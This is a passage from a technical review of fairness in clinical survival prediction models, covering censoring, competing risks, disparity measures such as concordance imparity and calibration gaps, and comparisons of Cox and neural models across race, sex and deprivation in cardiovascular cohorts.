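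Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) reached a more favourable conclusion about model size in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*. Across several types of network, larger models performed as well as or better than smaller ones on the worst group. On the bird photographs, replacing an 18-layer network with a 152-layer one reduced the worst-group error by about 18%. Both networks had already been trained on a large collection of other images. Networks trained from scratch did not improve with size.

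These results conflict less than they seem to, because Pham and colleagues trained their models without giving extra weight to small groups. Sagawa and colleagues had also found that, without that weighting, the worst-performing group did badly whatever the model's size, so a larger model could do little further harm.

Later work suggests that training choices matter at least as much as model size. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, found that larger pretrained networks did better on the group with the worst results when the outcomes in the training data were balanced by a suitable method. The gains reached 12 percentage points for networks that fitted the training data perfectly and 40 points for those that did not. Without suitable balancing, larger networks did no better on that group or did worse. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking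 Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, tested models on seven image datasets, including two of skin conditions. The training algorithm and learning rate affected the gaps between groups more than the network's depth did.

Medical data contain shortcuts too. Pham and colleagues describe X-ray models that detected a collapsed lung partly from the chest drain that doctors use to treat it. The models performed poorly on untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. The head-lice prescriptions in the New Zealand cardiovascular network could be a similar shortcut if they indicate hardship in some groups and not in others. Testing average accuracy is unlikely to expose such a shortcut. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that relying on a shortcut can improve predictions for new cases from the same population, so removing it may lower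 average accuracy.

None of these experiments used survival models. A DeepSurv network trained on tabular clinical data is usually much smaller than an image classifier, and its developers often stop training before it fits every death. Memorizing is most likely to be a problem when a dataset includes many patient characteristics and the smaller group has few events.

### The argument that simple rules create inequity

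Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, argue that simplifying a rule makes it less fair as well as less accurate. They imagine a programme that admits the applicants with the highest value on some measure, such as expected benefit. Applicants with the same characteristics have the same value regardless of group, but fewer members of the disadvantaged group have the characteristics that give high values. A simple rule ignores some characteristics and gives everyone who matches on the rest the same score, their average value. The programme is efficient if the people it admits have a high average value, and equitable if many of them are disadvantaged.

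Numbers make their main example easier to follow. Half of the applicants belong to each group. An applicant's value is 1 if they have two particular characteristics and almost 0 otherwise. In the advantaged group, 90% have the first characteristic and 80% have the second, compared with 10% and 20% in the disadvantaged group. A rule that uses only the first characteristic ranks half of all applicants at the top. Their average value is 0.74, and one in ten of them is from the disadvantaged group.

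However, 1% of all applicants are disadvantaged and have both characteristics. A rule that admits them first and then follows the simple rule is never worse than the simple rule alone, and it is both more efficient and more equitable when places are scarce. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that every simple rule can be improved in this way.

They also prove that simplifying a rule creates an incentive to discriminate. Among applicants with the first characteristic, the average value is about 0.8 in the advantaged group and 0.2 in the disadvantaged group, because fewer disadvantaged applicants have the second characteristic. An administrator who cannot see the second characteristic can therefore predict value better by using group membership, which would be irrelevant if both characteristics were visible. They compare this to a field experiment by Agan and Starr, in which racial gaps in callbacks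 for job applicants widened after local laws stopped employers from asking about criminal records.

A more accurate model is not necessarily fairer. The improved rule deliberately moves disadvantaged applicants to the front, which requires using their group membership. A perfectly accurate rule with places for 37% of applicants would admit everyone who has both characteristics, and only 2.7% of those admitted would be disadvantaged, compared with 10% under the simple rule.

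The theorem also has little bearing on the choice between Cox and DeepSurv. A linear Cox model can use all the characteristics that a network uses, and it gives nearly every patient a different score, so it is not simple in the theorem's sense. The argument is more relevant to choosing between a score with seven risk factors and one with 95. Even then, Kleinberg and Mullainathan assume perfect knowledge of each subgroup's average value. This leaves out the variance in averages estimated from a real dataset, where the 1% of applicants who should come first might be a few dozen people.

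Their definition of disadvantage fits some medical decisions better than others. If surgeons allocate organs by expected survival, a deprived group will probably have fewer patients with high values, as the theorem requires. But if a hospital gives extra care to the patients at highest risk, the deprived group will usually have more of them, and the theorem would then guarantee an improvement that favours the healthier group.

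### Errors that flexibility cannot remove

A flexible model can fit the outcomes in the training data more closely. If those outcomes are wrong or incomplete for one group, a closer fit reproduces the error.

A well-known medical example is an algorithm that used predicted healthcare costs as a stand-in for patients' needs. Obermeyer and colleagues found that this approach underestimated the needs of Black patients (cited in Jeanselme, Tom and Barrett, 2025, *Competing Risks*). The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so even a perfect prediction of cost would have understated Black patients' needs.

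Survival data have the same problem if doctors diagnose a disease less often in one group. Suppose that 10% of the patients in each of two groups have a heart attack within ten years, but the records include 90% of the heart attacks in one group and 70% in the other. A model that fits the records perfectly will predict risks of 9% and 7%, and testing it on the same records will not reveal the underestimates. Splitting the error into noise, bias and variance will not reveal them either, because all three measure error against the recorded outcome. Chen and colleagues explicitly leave biased outcomes out of their analysis.

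Unequal censoring is another source of error. Do, Chang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Fair Survival Time Prediction via Mutual Information Minimization* that minority patients and those with public insurance often have shorter follow-up, fewer visits and fewer laboratory tests in the records of academic hospitals. Shorter follow-up captures fewer events, which increases the model's variance. It is a worse problem if patients leave because of unrecorded changes in their health.

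Suppose that patients in two groups have the same 20% risk of dying in the second year of a study. Nobody leaves the first group, but the sicker half of the second group leaves after a year. The patients who leave have a 30% risk, and those who stay have a 10% risk. Only the patients who stay provide data on second-year deaths, so the model predicts a 20% risk for the first group and 10% for the second. A neural network would do no better than a linear model, because nothing recorded about the patients distinguishes those who left from those who stayed.

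Rahman and Purushotham (2022), in *Fair and Interpretable Models for Survival Analysis*, showed the effect of unequal censoring with data from SEER, a US cancer registry. A neural model predicted similar survival curves for all racial groups when they used only uncensored patients, but the curves moved apart when they artificially censored patients in some groups and not in others. They correct for censoring by weighting patients during training, much as the Brier score does in testing. This correction works only if the recorded characteristics explain who is censored.

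A network may also be unable to make up for a missing characteristic. Do and colleagues trained a neural Cox model without including patients' sex as an input. They used data from the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running US study of cardiovascular disease, and FLChain, a study of Minnesota residents aged 50 or over. The model overestimated women's risk in both cohorts, and two other neural models showed similar patterns. Part of the reason is probably that women had a lower risk than men with similar records. If that fully explained the error, the model should also have underestimated men's risk, but in FLChain its predictions for men were close to the observed survival.

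Finally, many analysts mishandle competing risks, which are events that make the event of interest impossible. Someone who dies of cancer can no longer have a heart attack, but analysts often treat such patients as censored, as if they might still have one later. This makes predicted risks too high. Jeanselme and colleagues prove that

(predicted risk − true risk) / predicted risk = P(a competing event comes first)

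where the probability on the right refers to people who would otherwise have had the event by the date in question. The error is therefore larger in groups with more competing events.

For example, suppose two groups have the same heart-attack hazard of 0.02 a year, but the hazard of dying from other causes is 0.01 in one group and 0.05 in the other. A model that treats these deaths as censoring predicts a ten-year risk of 18.1% for both groups, but the true risks are 17.3% and 14.4%. In simulations by Jeanselme and colleagues, neural networks that ignored competing risks made errors about as large as the formula predicts, and so did the Cox model.

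They then compared models on 4,434 participants in the Framingham study. Of those aged 50 or over, 25.6% died of other causes before developing cardiovascular disease, compared with 11.0% of younger participants. Accounting for these deaths in a neural model narrowed the gap in Brier score between the age groups by 0.017 at one year, but by only 0.002 at five years and 0.001 at ten, both less than the variation between test samples. The correction hardly changed how the model ranked patients. It did not help the linear models either. The Fine–Gray model, which adapts the Cox model to competing risks, had a ten-year Brier score of 0.085, compared with 0.084 for the Cox model.

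Small errors in predicted risk can still affect treatment. US guidelines recommend cholesterol-lowering drugs for many people over 40 with a ten-year risk of at least 10%. At this threshold, the neural model that accounted for competing deaths spared 1.8% of the participants over 40 unnecessary treatment but left an extra 0.2% untreated despite being at risk. Ignoring competing deaths caused 3.5 times as much extra overtreatment in men as in women. Competing deaths probably explain only part of this difference, since similar shares of men (18.9%) and women (16.8%) died of other causes. Men were also almost twice as likely to develop cardiovascular disease, so more of them may have been close to the threshold.

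## How group disparity is measured in survival models

A hospital can check whether its model is fair to women by comparing any of four things between women and men: how well the model ranks patients, how closely predicted risks match observed event rates, how often decisions at a treatment threshold are wrong, or the predicted risks alone, regardless of outcomes. These comparisons can give conflicting results. On FLChain, the study of older Minnesota residents, Do and colleagues tested a neural Cox model with a penalty on group differences in relative hazard. The penalty halved the gap in predicted survival between women and men but doubled the gap in calibration error.

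*Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 42 studies and found 63 fairness measures. Twelve compare ranking accuracy between groups, five compare calibration, and five compare overall error, such as the Brier score, which reflects both. Another 26 compare decisions at a threshold with outcomes, and 15 use only the predictions or decisions. Only 19 of the 63 were designed for health care.

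The choice of measure depends partly on whether the hospital trusts its records. If doctors miss more heart attacks in one group, comparing the model's accuracy across groups will not reveal it, because accuracy is measured against those records. Comparing only the predictions avoids this problem, but it treats every difference in predicted risk between groups as a fault in the model, even when the true risks differ.

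### Concordance imparity

In *Longitudinal Fairness with Censorship*, Zhang and Weiss (2022) defined concordance imparity, the best-known ranking measure of group disparity in survival models. It pairs each patient in a group with every comparable patient in the dataset, inside or outside the group. The group's score is the share of these pairs that the model ranks correctly, with tied predictions counted as half correct. Concordance imparity is the largest difference between any two groups' scores.

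Take five patients from two groups:

| Patient | Outcome | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Died after 1 year | 0.8 |
| B1 | Died after 2 years | 0.3 |
| A2 | Died after 3 years | 0.6 |
| B2 | Died after 4 years | 0.4 |
| A3 | Alive after 5 years | 0.2 |

All ten pairs are comparable, and the model gets two of them wrong, because B1 died before A2 and B2 but has a lower predicted risk than either. Group A's three patients take part in 12 comparisons, 11 of them correct, for a score of 0.917. Group B's two patients take part in eight, five of them correct, for a score of 0.625. The concordance imparity is the difference between the two scores, 0.292.

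Now suppose B2 had left the study after 18 months. Nobody would know whether B2 outlived B1, A2 or A3, so those three pairs can't be scored. Group A's score becomes 9/10 and group B's 3/4, and the imparity falls to 0.15. The model's predictions are the same, but one of its two mistakes is no longer counted.

The result also depends on which pairs of patients are compared. If the hospital compares patients only with others in their own group, group A scores 1 and group B scores 0, since the model ranks B's only pair wrongly. Do and colleagues recommend reporting both within-group and pooled scores, because each can miss a disparity. In one of their examples, a model underestimates the risk of everyone in one group. It ranks patients perfectly within each group, but the pooled scores are 0.93 and 0.64. In another, the within-group scores are 0.95 and 0.53, but the pooled scores are 0.89 and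 0.82.

They treat their pooled version as the same measure as concordance imparity, but the two formulas differ. Do and colleagues count a pair only for the group of the patient who had the event first, so group A scores 1 and group B scores 0.5 in the original five-patient example. Zhang and Weiss count a pair for both patients' groups. Underestimating risk in group B therefore lowers group A's score too, which can hide part of the disparity.

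Published values of concordance imparity vary more than they should. On SUPPORT, a study of seriously ill hospital patients in the US, Zhang and Weiss report a concordance imparity between women and men of 0.175 for the Cox model, while Hu and Chen report 0.014 for the same model, dataset and attribute. The overall C-index also differed (0.74 and 0.60), so the teams evidently prepared the data differently, but that hardly explains a twelvefold difference. Matos and colleagues advise against using concordance imparity for now because it lacks a clear motivation, sufficient implementation details or thorough clinical validation. They do recommend comparing groups on the area under the ROC curve, the equivalent of the C-index for yes-or-no outcomes.

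### Calibration gaps

To measure calibration in one group, an analyst can sort its patients into bins by predicted risk and compare each bin's average prediction with its observed risk. Because of censoring, the observed risk usually comes from a Kaplan–Meier curve. The curve is calculated by multiplying, at each event time, the share of patients surviving so far by the share of those still under observation who survive that time. The expected calibration error is the average absolute difference between predicted and observed risk across the bins, and the calibration gap is the difference in this error between groups.

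Taking absolute values discards the direction of the error. If a model overstates risk by ten percentage points for women and understates it by ten points for men, the calibration error is 0.10 in both groups and the gap is zero, even though women may get unnecessary treatment and men too little. Matos and colleagues advise showing a calibration plot for every group, which would reveal these opposite errors.

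Zhang and Weiss instead apply the Hosmer–Lemeshow significance test to each group. A model passes if the test finds no significant miscalibration in any group. It can also pass if its errors are similar across groups, even if those errors are large.

A model passes this test more easily in small groups. Suppose it predicts that 30% of the patients in a bin will survive, and 40% do. That bin adds about 0.5 to the test statistic if it contains 10 patients, and about 48 if it contains 1,000. With ten bins, a model fails when the total exceeds roughly 16. The model would therefore pass in a minority group of 100 patients even if every bin had an error of this size, but a single such bin would make it fail in a majority group of 10,000.

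Calibration also worsens more than ranking when one group has shorter follow-up. Do and colleagues cut the men's follow-up in the FLChain training data from 15 years to as little as 7. The gap in Brier score between the sexes grew and calibration worsened, but the ranking measures changed relatively little. They suspect that shorter follow-up distorts the baseline survival curve, which does not affect a Cox model's ranking. Checking only concordance imparity would probably have missed most of the deterioration.

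### Measures that compare only predictions

The simplest of these measures is the largest gap between any group's average predicted survival and the average for all patients. Rahman and Purushotham applied it to a Cox model on FLChain and got 0.209 for age and 0.003 for sex. The value for age is large mostly because older people die sooner. Hu and Chen object to such measures for this reason, and argue that the model's accuracy should be similar across age groups.

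Rahman and Purushotham also proposed two measures aimed at censoring. Their individual measure pairs each censored patient with each patient who had the event, provided the censored one left no later than the other's event. If two such patients have similar characteristics, the model should predict similar survival for them. Each pair adds

max(0, |S1 − S2| − αD)

where S1 and S2 are the two predicted survival probabilities at a given time, D is the distance between the patients' characteristics, and α is a tolerance constant that the analyst chooses. The measure divides the total by the number of possible censored–uncensored pairs. The group measure does the same but includes only pairs from the same group.

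Despite its name, the group measure does not compare one group with another, so a model that gave every man a 90% chance of survival and every woman 50% would get a perfect score of zero. Neither measure reflects whether predictions are correct, and follow-up times only determine which pairs to include.

The tolerance constant α has a large effect on the score. Suppose two patients have predicted survival of 0.70 and 0.64, and the distance between them is 0.5. With α = 0.01, the predictions may differ by 0.005 without penalty, so the pair adds 0.055 to the score. With α = 0.1 it adds 0.01, and with α = 0.2 it adds nothing. If every pair falls within its tolerance, the model's score is zero.

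Several models reached that score in Hu and Chen's experiments, where the constant was 0.01. One was a neural Cox model on FLChain with worst-case training, which minimizes the error of the worst-served subpopulation above a minimum size. It scored zero on both censoring-based measures, but its concordance imparity between age groups was 0.023, compared with 0.003 for an ordinary DeepSurv. A model whose predictions all fall within a very narrow range satisfies the tolerance but can still rank patients more accurately in some groups than in others. The exact zeros disappeared when Hu and Chen lowered the constant.

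A model can also score zero because there are no pairs to compare. In a version of the data with no censored patients, every model that Rahman and Purushotham tested scored 0.000 on both measures for this reason, but they still had gaps in average predicted survival.

In *Censored Fairness through Awareness*, Zhang, Hernandez-Boussard and Weiss avoid the constant by comparing rankings. For each patient, they rank the most similar patients, first by characteristics and then by predicted risk, and check how well the two rankings agree. The analyst still has to decide what makes two patients similar, which may be harder than choosing the constant.

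### Missing outcomes and small groups

Censoring affects calibration and error rates at a threshold in the same way as it affects the Brier score, and the same correction, inverse-probability weighting, applies. Each patient whose outcome is known gets a weight of 1/G, where G is the estimated probability of remaining uncensored. When comparing groups, G has to reflect which patients leave follow-up within each group.

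Suppose a group has 100 patients, half of whom live far from the hospital. The five-year risk of death is 40% for the distant patients and 10% for the others, so the overall risk is 25%. Half of the distant patients drop out before anyone dies, and 15 of the remaining 75 patients die, or 20%. A model that correctly predicts an average risk of 25% then seems to overstate it by five points, and comparing this group with a fully observed one would show a calibration gap that doesn't exist. Giving each remaining distant patient a weight of 2 restores the true 25%. Giving everyone in the group the same weight of 1.33, based on its overall dropout rate, would leave the estimate at 20%.

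Ignoring censoring can also make a model look more accurate for a group than it is. The Brier formula that Do and colleagues give has no censoring weights, so a patient who leaves the study early adds no error but still counts in the denominator. If two groups both have an error of 0.15 among patients with known outcomes, and 40% of one group leaves early, that group scores 0.09 instead of 0.15.

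Weighting makes results less reliable when few patients remain. If only one in 20 of the distant patients stays, each remaining patient counts as 20, so a single death can change the group's result.

Small groups give unstable estimates even without censoring. In the version of SUPPORT that Do and colleagues used, 7,191 patients were White and 191 belonged to the smallest racial category. They set aside a fifth of the data for testing, which would be about 1,438 White patients and 38 from the smallest category. If 70% of a group dies, the 95% margin of error for the observed death rate is about 2 percentage points with 1,438 patients and 15 points with 38.

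Chance also makes the measured gap larger on average, because the gap is the largest difference between any two groups and can never be negative. If a model is equally accurate in every group and each group's C-index has a standard error of 0.03, the average measured gap would be about 0.034 with two groups and 0.062 with four. Dividing patients by race, sex and age at once therefore tends to produce larger measured gaps, even when the model is equally accurate for everyone.

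Matos and colleagues found that studies rarely report confidence intervals for fairness measures. Hu and Chen do report standard deviations over ten repetitions, and DeepSurv's concordance imparity on FLChain averaged 0.003 with a standard deviation of 0.002. But all ten repetitions used the same test patients, so the standard deviation understates the true uncertainty.

One way to check a measure is to put a known bias into a dataset and see whether the measure detects it. Sonabend and colleagues did this in 2022 with existing measures of survival accuracy and calibration. According to Hu and Chen, their changes to the data included removing patients from disadvantaged groups. Removing patients imitates a shortage of data but leaves the remaining outcomes correct, so it cannot test whether a measure would detect missed diagnoses.

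### Why a smaller gap can mean a worse model

A model that gives everyone the same risk is useless for deciding whom to treat first, but it has no gap between groups in predictions or ranking. Every pair of patients is tied, so every group gets a ranking score of 0.5.

Suppose two groups of equal size have true five-year risks of 10% and 30%, with constant event rates and nobody lost to follow-up. One model predicts 20% for everyone, while a slightly more flexible model predicts each group's true risk.

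| Measure | Same risk for everyone | True average for each group |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in mean predicted risk | 0 | 0.20 |
| Concordance imparity | 0 | 0.065 |
| Gap in absolute calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| Gap in signed calibration error | 0.20 | 0 |
| Gap in Brier score | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| C-index for all patients | 0.50 | 0.64 |

The flexible model is better for both groups. It is perfectly calibrated in each, and the ranking score rises from 0.50 to 0.68 in the low-risk group and to 0.61 in the high-risk group. But two of the gaps widen because the model captures a real difference in risk. Only the signed calibration gap shows the improvement. The Brier score gap stays at 0.12 because it comes from noise. Deaths are harder to predict when 30% of patients die than when 10% do.

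The same problem appears in real results. On FLChain, the two models that Rahman and Purushotham trained with both censoring weights and a fairness penalty had the lowest scores on the individual and censoring-based measures, which are meant to indicate the greatest fairness. Their Brier scores were 0.462 and 0.485, compared with 0.149 for the ordinary Cox model. Predicting a 50% chance of survival for every patient would score 0.25.

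Reporting each group's accuracy as well as the difference reveals such failures and shows how a gap narrowed. When Zhang and Weiss added a fairness criterion to a random forest on SUPPORT, the difference in C-index between women and men fell from 0.20 to 0.09. Women's C-index rose from 0.60 to 0.70, while men's fell from 0.80 to 0.79. Lowering men's C-index to 0.69 and leaving women's at 0.60 would have produced the same gap. Reducing the better-served group's accuracy without improving anyone else's is called levelling down.

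Matos and colleagues suggest requiring a minimum acceptable performance for every group instead of pursuing equality regardless of the consequences. They point out that the same gap may have very different clinical implications when two groups score 0.90 and 0.80 than when they score 0.70 and 0.60. A minimum would also reject a model that gives everyone the same risk, whereas a limit on the gap would accept it.

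### An Alzheimer's study in which the order of models changed

Even with one measure and one dataset, the fairest model can depend on which patients are compared. In *Investigating Trustworthiness of Nonparametric Deep Survival Models for Alzheimer's Disease Progression Analysis*, Thrasher, Kotlowski and colleagues (2026) trained five neural models on 98 characteristics from a large US research database to predict the time until an Alzheimer's diagnosis. They adapted concordance imparity to models that predict a survival curve instead of a single risk score. The table gives averages over three training runs.

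| Model | C-index | Gap by sex | Gap by race | Gap by education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLL (a basic discrete-time network) | 0.865 | 0.021 | 0.173 | 0.067 |
| DeepHit | 0.862 | 0.034 | 0.189 | 0.076 |
| N-MTLR | 0.864 | 0.030 | 0.186 | 0.045 |
| RPS (trained for calibration) | 0.860 | 0.054 | 0.149 | 0.107 |
| RPS with a ranking term | 0.861 | 0.057 | 0.162 | 0.111 |

The two RPS models had the smallest gaps by race and the largest by sex and education. Their advantage on race is doubtful because the race gaps had standard deviations of 0.026 to 0.049 across runs, about as large as the differences between models. The differences by sex and education were clearer. All five models had nearly the same overall C-index, so a hospital choosing on accuracy alone would probably not have noticed these differences.

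NLL had the smallest ranking gap between women and men, but its calibration was better for men. To test calibration, Thrasher and colleagues compared each group's average predicted curve with its Kaplan–Meier curve on 1,000 random resamples of the patients, and reported a difference only if the 95% interval excluded zero. This accounts for small groups better than a single estimate does. But it compares only averages, so it would miss a model that overstates risk for some women and understates it equally for others.

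The study included neither a Cox model nor DeepSurv, so its results cannot establish whether more flexible models widened the gaps. Removing race as an input reduced DeepHit's race gap from 0.189 to 0.103 and raised its C-index very slightly, but hardly changed N-MTLR's race gap. The outcomes were uncertain, because only an autopsy can confirm Alzheimer's disease and some patients' diagnoses changed between visits. If doctors diagnose one group less reliably than another, part of the measured gap may come from the diagnoses.

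## Accuracy by race, sex and deprivation in clinical cohorts

To find out whether flexibility helps some groups more than others, researchers need to train linear and neural models on the same patients, using the same input variables, and report each model's accuracy in each group. Few studies do this. The two that come closest both predict cardiovascular disease, and in both, the neural networks were at best slightly more accurate than Cox models in any group and sometimes less accurate. Models that use patients' whole medical records have improved accuracy much more, probably because they have more information.

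### Black and White adults in six American cohorts

Deng and colleagues trained their models on five combined cohorts totalling 23,216 people aged 40 to 79, of whom 16% had a heart attack or stroke, or died from another coronary event, during follow-up. They tested the models on a sixth cohort, the Multi-Ethnic Study of Atherosclerosis (MESA), with 4,259 people.

They trained five models separately for White men, White women, Black men and Black women, each using the seven risk factors in the Pooled Cohort Equations. The equations are Cox models that include some interactions with age. A second Cox model could include any statistically significant interaction between two risk factors. The three neural models were DeepSurv, a similar network called Cox-nnet, and Nnet-survival, which predicts a separate risk for each interval of time and does not assume proportional hazards.

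The table shows the most accurate model in each group. The cross-validation results are averages over 100 rounds of training on nine-tenths of the five cohorts and testing on the rest.

| Group | People | Events | Best C-index in cross-validation | Best C-index in MESA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 8,644 | 1,788 | 0.7371 (DeepSurv) | 0.7032 (DeepSurv) |
| White women | 10,719 | 1,217 | 0.7972 (DeepSurv and Cox with interactions) | 0.7282 (Cox-nnet) |
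| Black men | 1,354 | 300 | 0.6981 (Pooled Cohort Equations) | 0.6811 (Pooled Cohort Equations) |
| Black women | 2,499 | 400 | 0.7886 (DeepSurv) | 0.7316 (DeepSurv) |

Black men were the smallest group and the only one in which the equations ranked patients best. In cross-validation, both Cox models were also better calibrated than the networks for Black men. DeepSurv ranked patients better than the equations did among White men but not among Black men, so replacing the equations with DeepSurv would have slightly widened the gap in C-index between the two groups. Deng and colleagues describe the networks' leads in the other three groups as slim.

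The only significant difference between a network and the equations was DeepSurv's lead among Black women (p < 0.005). They had the fewest events of any group in MESA, at 63. Since fewer events make a difference harder to detect, their gain was probably the largest. Deng and colleagues compared three networks with the equations in four groups. If no network were really better, at least one of 12 independent comparisons would still give a p-value that low about 6% of the time. The gain may well be real, but it should be confirmed in another cohort.

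The results for Black men fit the idea that networks need more patients than linear models, but sample size cannot fully explain the differences between groups. Black women had only 100 more events than Black men, yet gained the most from DeepSurv. White women had three times as many events as Black women, but a Cox model with interactions did as well as DeepSurv for them in cross-validation.

Black men were also more likely than White men to have diabetes (about 13% compared with 3%) and to smoke. The best model for Black men had a lower C-index than the best model for any other group, so the seven risk factors may explain less of the risk in Black men.

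Deng and colleagues could have tested the effect of sample size by training the models on 1,354 randomly chosen White men. If DeepSurv had then performed worse than the equations, the likely cause would have been too little data. They could also have trained one network on everyone, with race and sex as inputs, so that it could learn about Black men's risk partly from the other groups.

The cross-validation may also have favoured the networks, because Deng and colleagues chose their settings using some of the same people, but it may have favoured the equations too, because their risk factors and interactions were originally chosen using these cohorts. MESA is a cleaner test, but it had only 85 events among Black men, so a C-index of 0.68 has a margin of error of about 0.065. A difference between two models tested on the same people is usually more precise.

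In MESA, all five models greatly overestimated risk in every group. The highest predicted risks were about 43% for women and 60% for men, but the highest observed rates were about 18% and 20%. MESA is more recent than the other cohorts, and its intensive screening may have led more participants to take preventive medicine. Rescaling the predictions to MESA's own event rates removed much of the error. A hospital that adopted any of these models, including a neural network, without rescaling it could therefore overtreat patients of both races and sexes. The American Heart Association has since published new equations, called PREVENT.

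### English patients and a more diverse test in London

Liu, Krentz and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison in *Benchmarking survival machine learning models for 10-year cardiovascular disease risk prediction*, using English general practice records of 469,496 people aged 40 to 85. They trained separate models for men and women. They gave every model the risk factors in QRISK3, a Cox-based score that doctors in the UK use to decide who needs preventive treatment. These factors include ethnicity, deprivation, smoking, blood pressure and a range of illnesses. The Cox model also included QRISK3's interaction terms.

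Training excluded all the London practices. About 65% of the London patients were White, compared with 94% elsewhere. London patients were also more deprived, with an average Townsend score of about 7.4, compared with 4.6 elsewhere. The table shows the area under the ROC curve.

| Model | Men outside London | Men in London | Women outside London | Women in London |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cox | 0.721 | 0.723 | 0.758 | 0.766 |
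| DeepSurv | 0.727 | 0.716 | 0.751 | 0.764 |
| DeepHit | 0.729 | 0.722 | 0.762 | 0.766 |
| Random survival forest | 0.732 | 0.704 | 0.771 | 0.730 |

Liu and colleagues' conclusion that machine learning outperforms conventional models is mostly true outside London, but in London no model beat Cox on these risk factors. Two kinds of boosted trees, which the table leaves out, also did worse there. The differences between Cox and the two networks are small relative to the margin of error, which is between 0.006 and 0.008 for most of the figures. The forest's decline in London is too large to be due to chance.

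Among patients living outside London, DeepSurv narrowed the gap in ranking accuracy between men and women from 0.037 under Cox to 0.024, but about half of this came from ranking women less accurately. Among those in London, it widened the gap from 0.043 to 0.048 and ranked both sexes slightly less accurately than Cox did.

Liu and colleagues attribute the forest's decline to London's different ethnic mix, but it could also be due to overlap between the training and test data outside London. Each person could contribute several ten-year periods, starting at different ages, and they treated these as independent records when they split the data at random. The same person could therefore appear in both sets. A flexible model can memorize individual patients, which would inflate its accuracy outside London but not in London, where the patients were new to every model.

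The London results combine all ethnic groups. White patients made up two-thirds of the sample, so one model could do better than another for Bangladeshi patients, for example, but worse overall. Cox and DeepSurv had nearly the same Brier scores in both sexes. Most models were poorly calibrated in London for predicted risks above 20%, especially the forest model and DeepHit.

### Whole medical records

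*Refined selection of individuals for preventive cardiovascular disease treatment* (Rao, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger gain with TRisk, a transformer, which is the type of network behind most language models. TRisk reads a patient's medical history as a sequence of events, each labelled with the patient's age. The history can include any of 3,858 diagnoses, 390 categories of medicine, 1,439 laboratory tests and 679 procedures.

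TRisk was trained on 2.2 million people in England and tested on 747,076 from other practices. The C-index was 0.831 for QRISK3, 0.846 for DeepSurv and 0.910 for TRisk. DeepSurv used the same variables as QRISK3, so the difference of 0.015 between them is a rough estimate of the gain from a more flexible model. TRisk's further gain of 0.064 reflects both fuller records and a different kind of network.

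Even the 0.015 probably overstates the benefit of flexibility, because Rao and colleagues trained DeepSurv on their own data but used QRISK3 as published. Retraining can improve a linear model too, as Cho, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Pre-existing and machine learning-based models for cardiovascular risk prediction*, found with about 200,000 Korean adults. The published Pooled Cohort Equations scored 0.738, compared with 0.749 for a logistic regression trained on Korean data and 0.751 for a neural network. The logistic regression achieved most of the network's gain and was better calibrated.

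Rao and colleagues did not train a penalized Cox model on the same records, so their results cannot separate the effect of the fuller records from that of the transformer. Dolezalova and colleagues, cited by Deng and colleagues, made a similar comparison in the UK Biobank with 608 characteristics per person. Cox and DeepSurv both beat an established risk score, but their C-indices were almost identical, so the extra information helped in that study and DeepSurv's flexibility did not.

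TRisk's advantage may also depend on gaps in the data. Total cholesterol was missing for 73% of patients and smoking status for 48%, so QRISK3 and DeepSurv often relied on estimates of their main risk factors. TRisk used whatever was in the record, and a doctor's decision to order a test can itself be a sign of risk. Half of the patients had less than 2.5 years of follow-up, so many of the events probably happened soon after the prediction. Some of those patients may already have been undergoing tests for suspected heart disease.

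TRisk ranked patients by risk more accurately than QRISK3 and DeepSurv did, in both women and men and at every level of deprivation. Its accuracy did not differ significantly between these groups and varied less than the other models' accuracy. With more than 33,000 events in the test data, a large gap would have been easy to detect. TRisk did not receive sex or deprivation as inputs, but similar models can infer a patient's sex from the rest of the record.

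These results cover only ranking. Rao and colleagues did not report calibration by sex or deprivation, so TRisk could still overstate risk for one group. They also excluded anyone with no medical records at the start of follow-up. A doctor could calculate QRISK3 for such a person after a few questions and measurements, but TRisk would have no input. If people in deprived areas see doctors less often for the same illnesses, their records will be less complete.

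Rao and colleagues did not compare ethnic groups, and ethnicity was unknown for two-thirds of the patients. The test data included 5,393 people recorded as Black. At the average event rate, about 240 of them would have developed cardiovascular disease, enough for a rough estimate of accuracy. The 449 people recorded as Bangladeshi would have had about 20 events, too few for even a rough estimate.

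At the 10% risk threshold that British guidelines recommend, QRISK3 selected 272 of every 1,000 people for treatment, 36 of whom later had an event, while TRisk selected 216, 39 of whom had one. These figures are not adjusted for censoring, and Rao and colleagues do not break them down by group. The benefit of selecting fewer people could therefore differ between groups, even though TRisk ranks patients about equally well in every group they tested.

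The medical news site MDedge describes a study that added data about each patient's neighbourhood, such as household income and unemployment, to machine-learning models for patients in hospital with heart failure. The added data improved predictions of death in hospital for Black patients but not for others.

### Turning the same risk factors into text

In *Estimating 10-Year Cardiovascular Disease Risk in Primary Prevention*, Liu (2025), who also led the London comparison, tested a model that combines text with numerical measurements. Liu generated the text from coded fields, not doctors' notes. The sentences described a patient as, for example, a middle-aged adult who was overweight and used to smoke. They add no information to the codes, so they don't give the model the same advantage as TRisk. They also lose some information, because they replace exact age with one of four age bands.

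In London, the text model had an area under the ROC curve of 0.736 for men and 0.775 for women. The earlier Cox models scored 0.725 and 0.769 when they also used each patient's QRISK3 score, so the gain was about 0.01 for men and less for women. This is a closer comparison than the table above because the text model also used a QRISK3 risk category, although the two studies selected slightly different records.

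Accuracy was lowest among South Asian men, and the difference from White men was larger than chance would explain. Among women, accuracy was somewhat lower for South Asian patients and lower still for Black patients. Accuracy also tended to fall as deprivation increased, but among men it was noticeably lower in the second most deprived fifth of the population and partly recovered in the most deprived fifth.

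Liu summarizes these differences with I², the share of the variation between groups that exceeds what chance would produce. Across White, Asian and Black patients, I² was 93% for men and 91% for women. I² does not measure the size of a gap, so in a large enough sample, a difference of 0.01 between groups can produce an I² above 90%.

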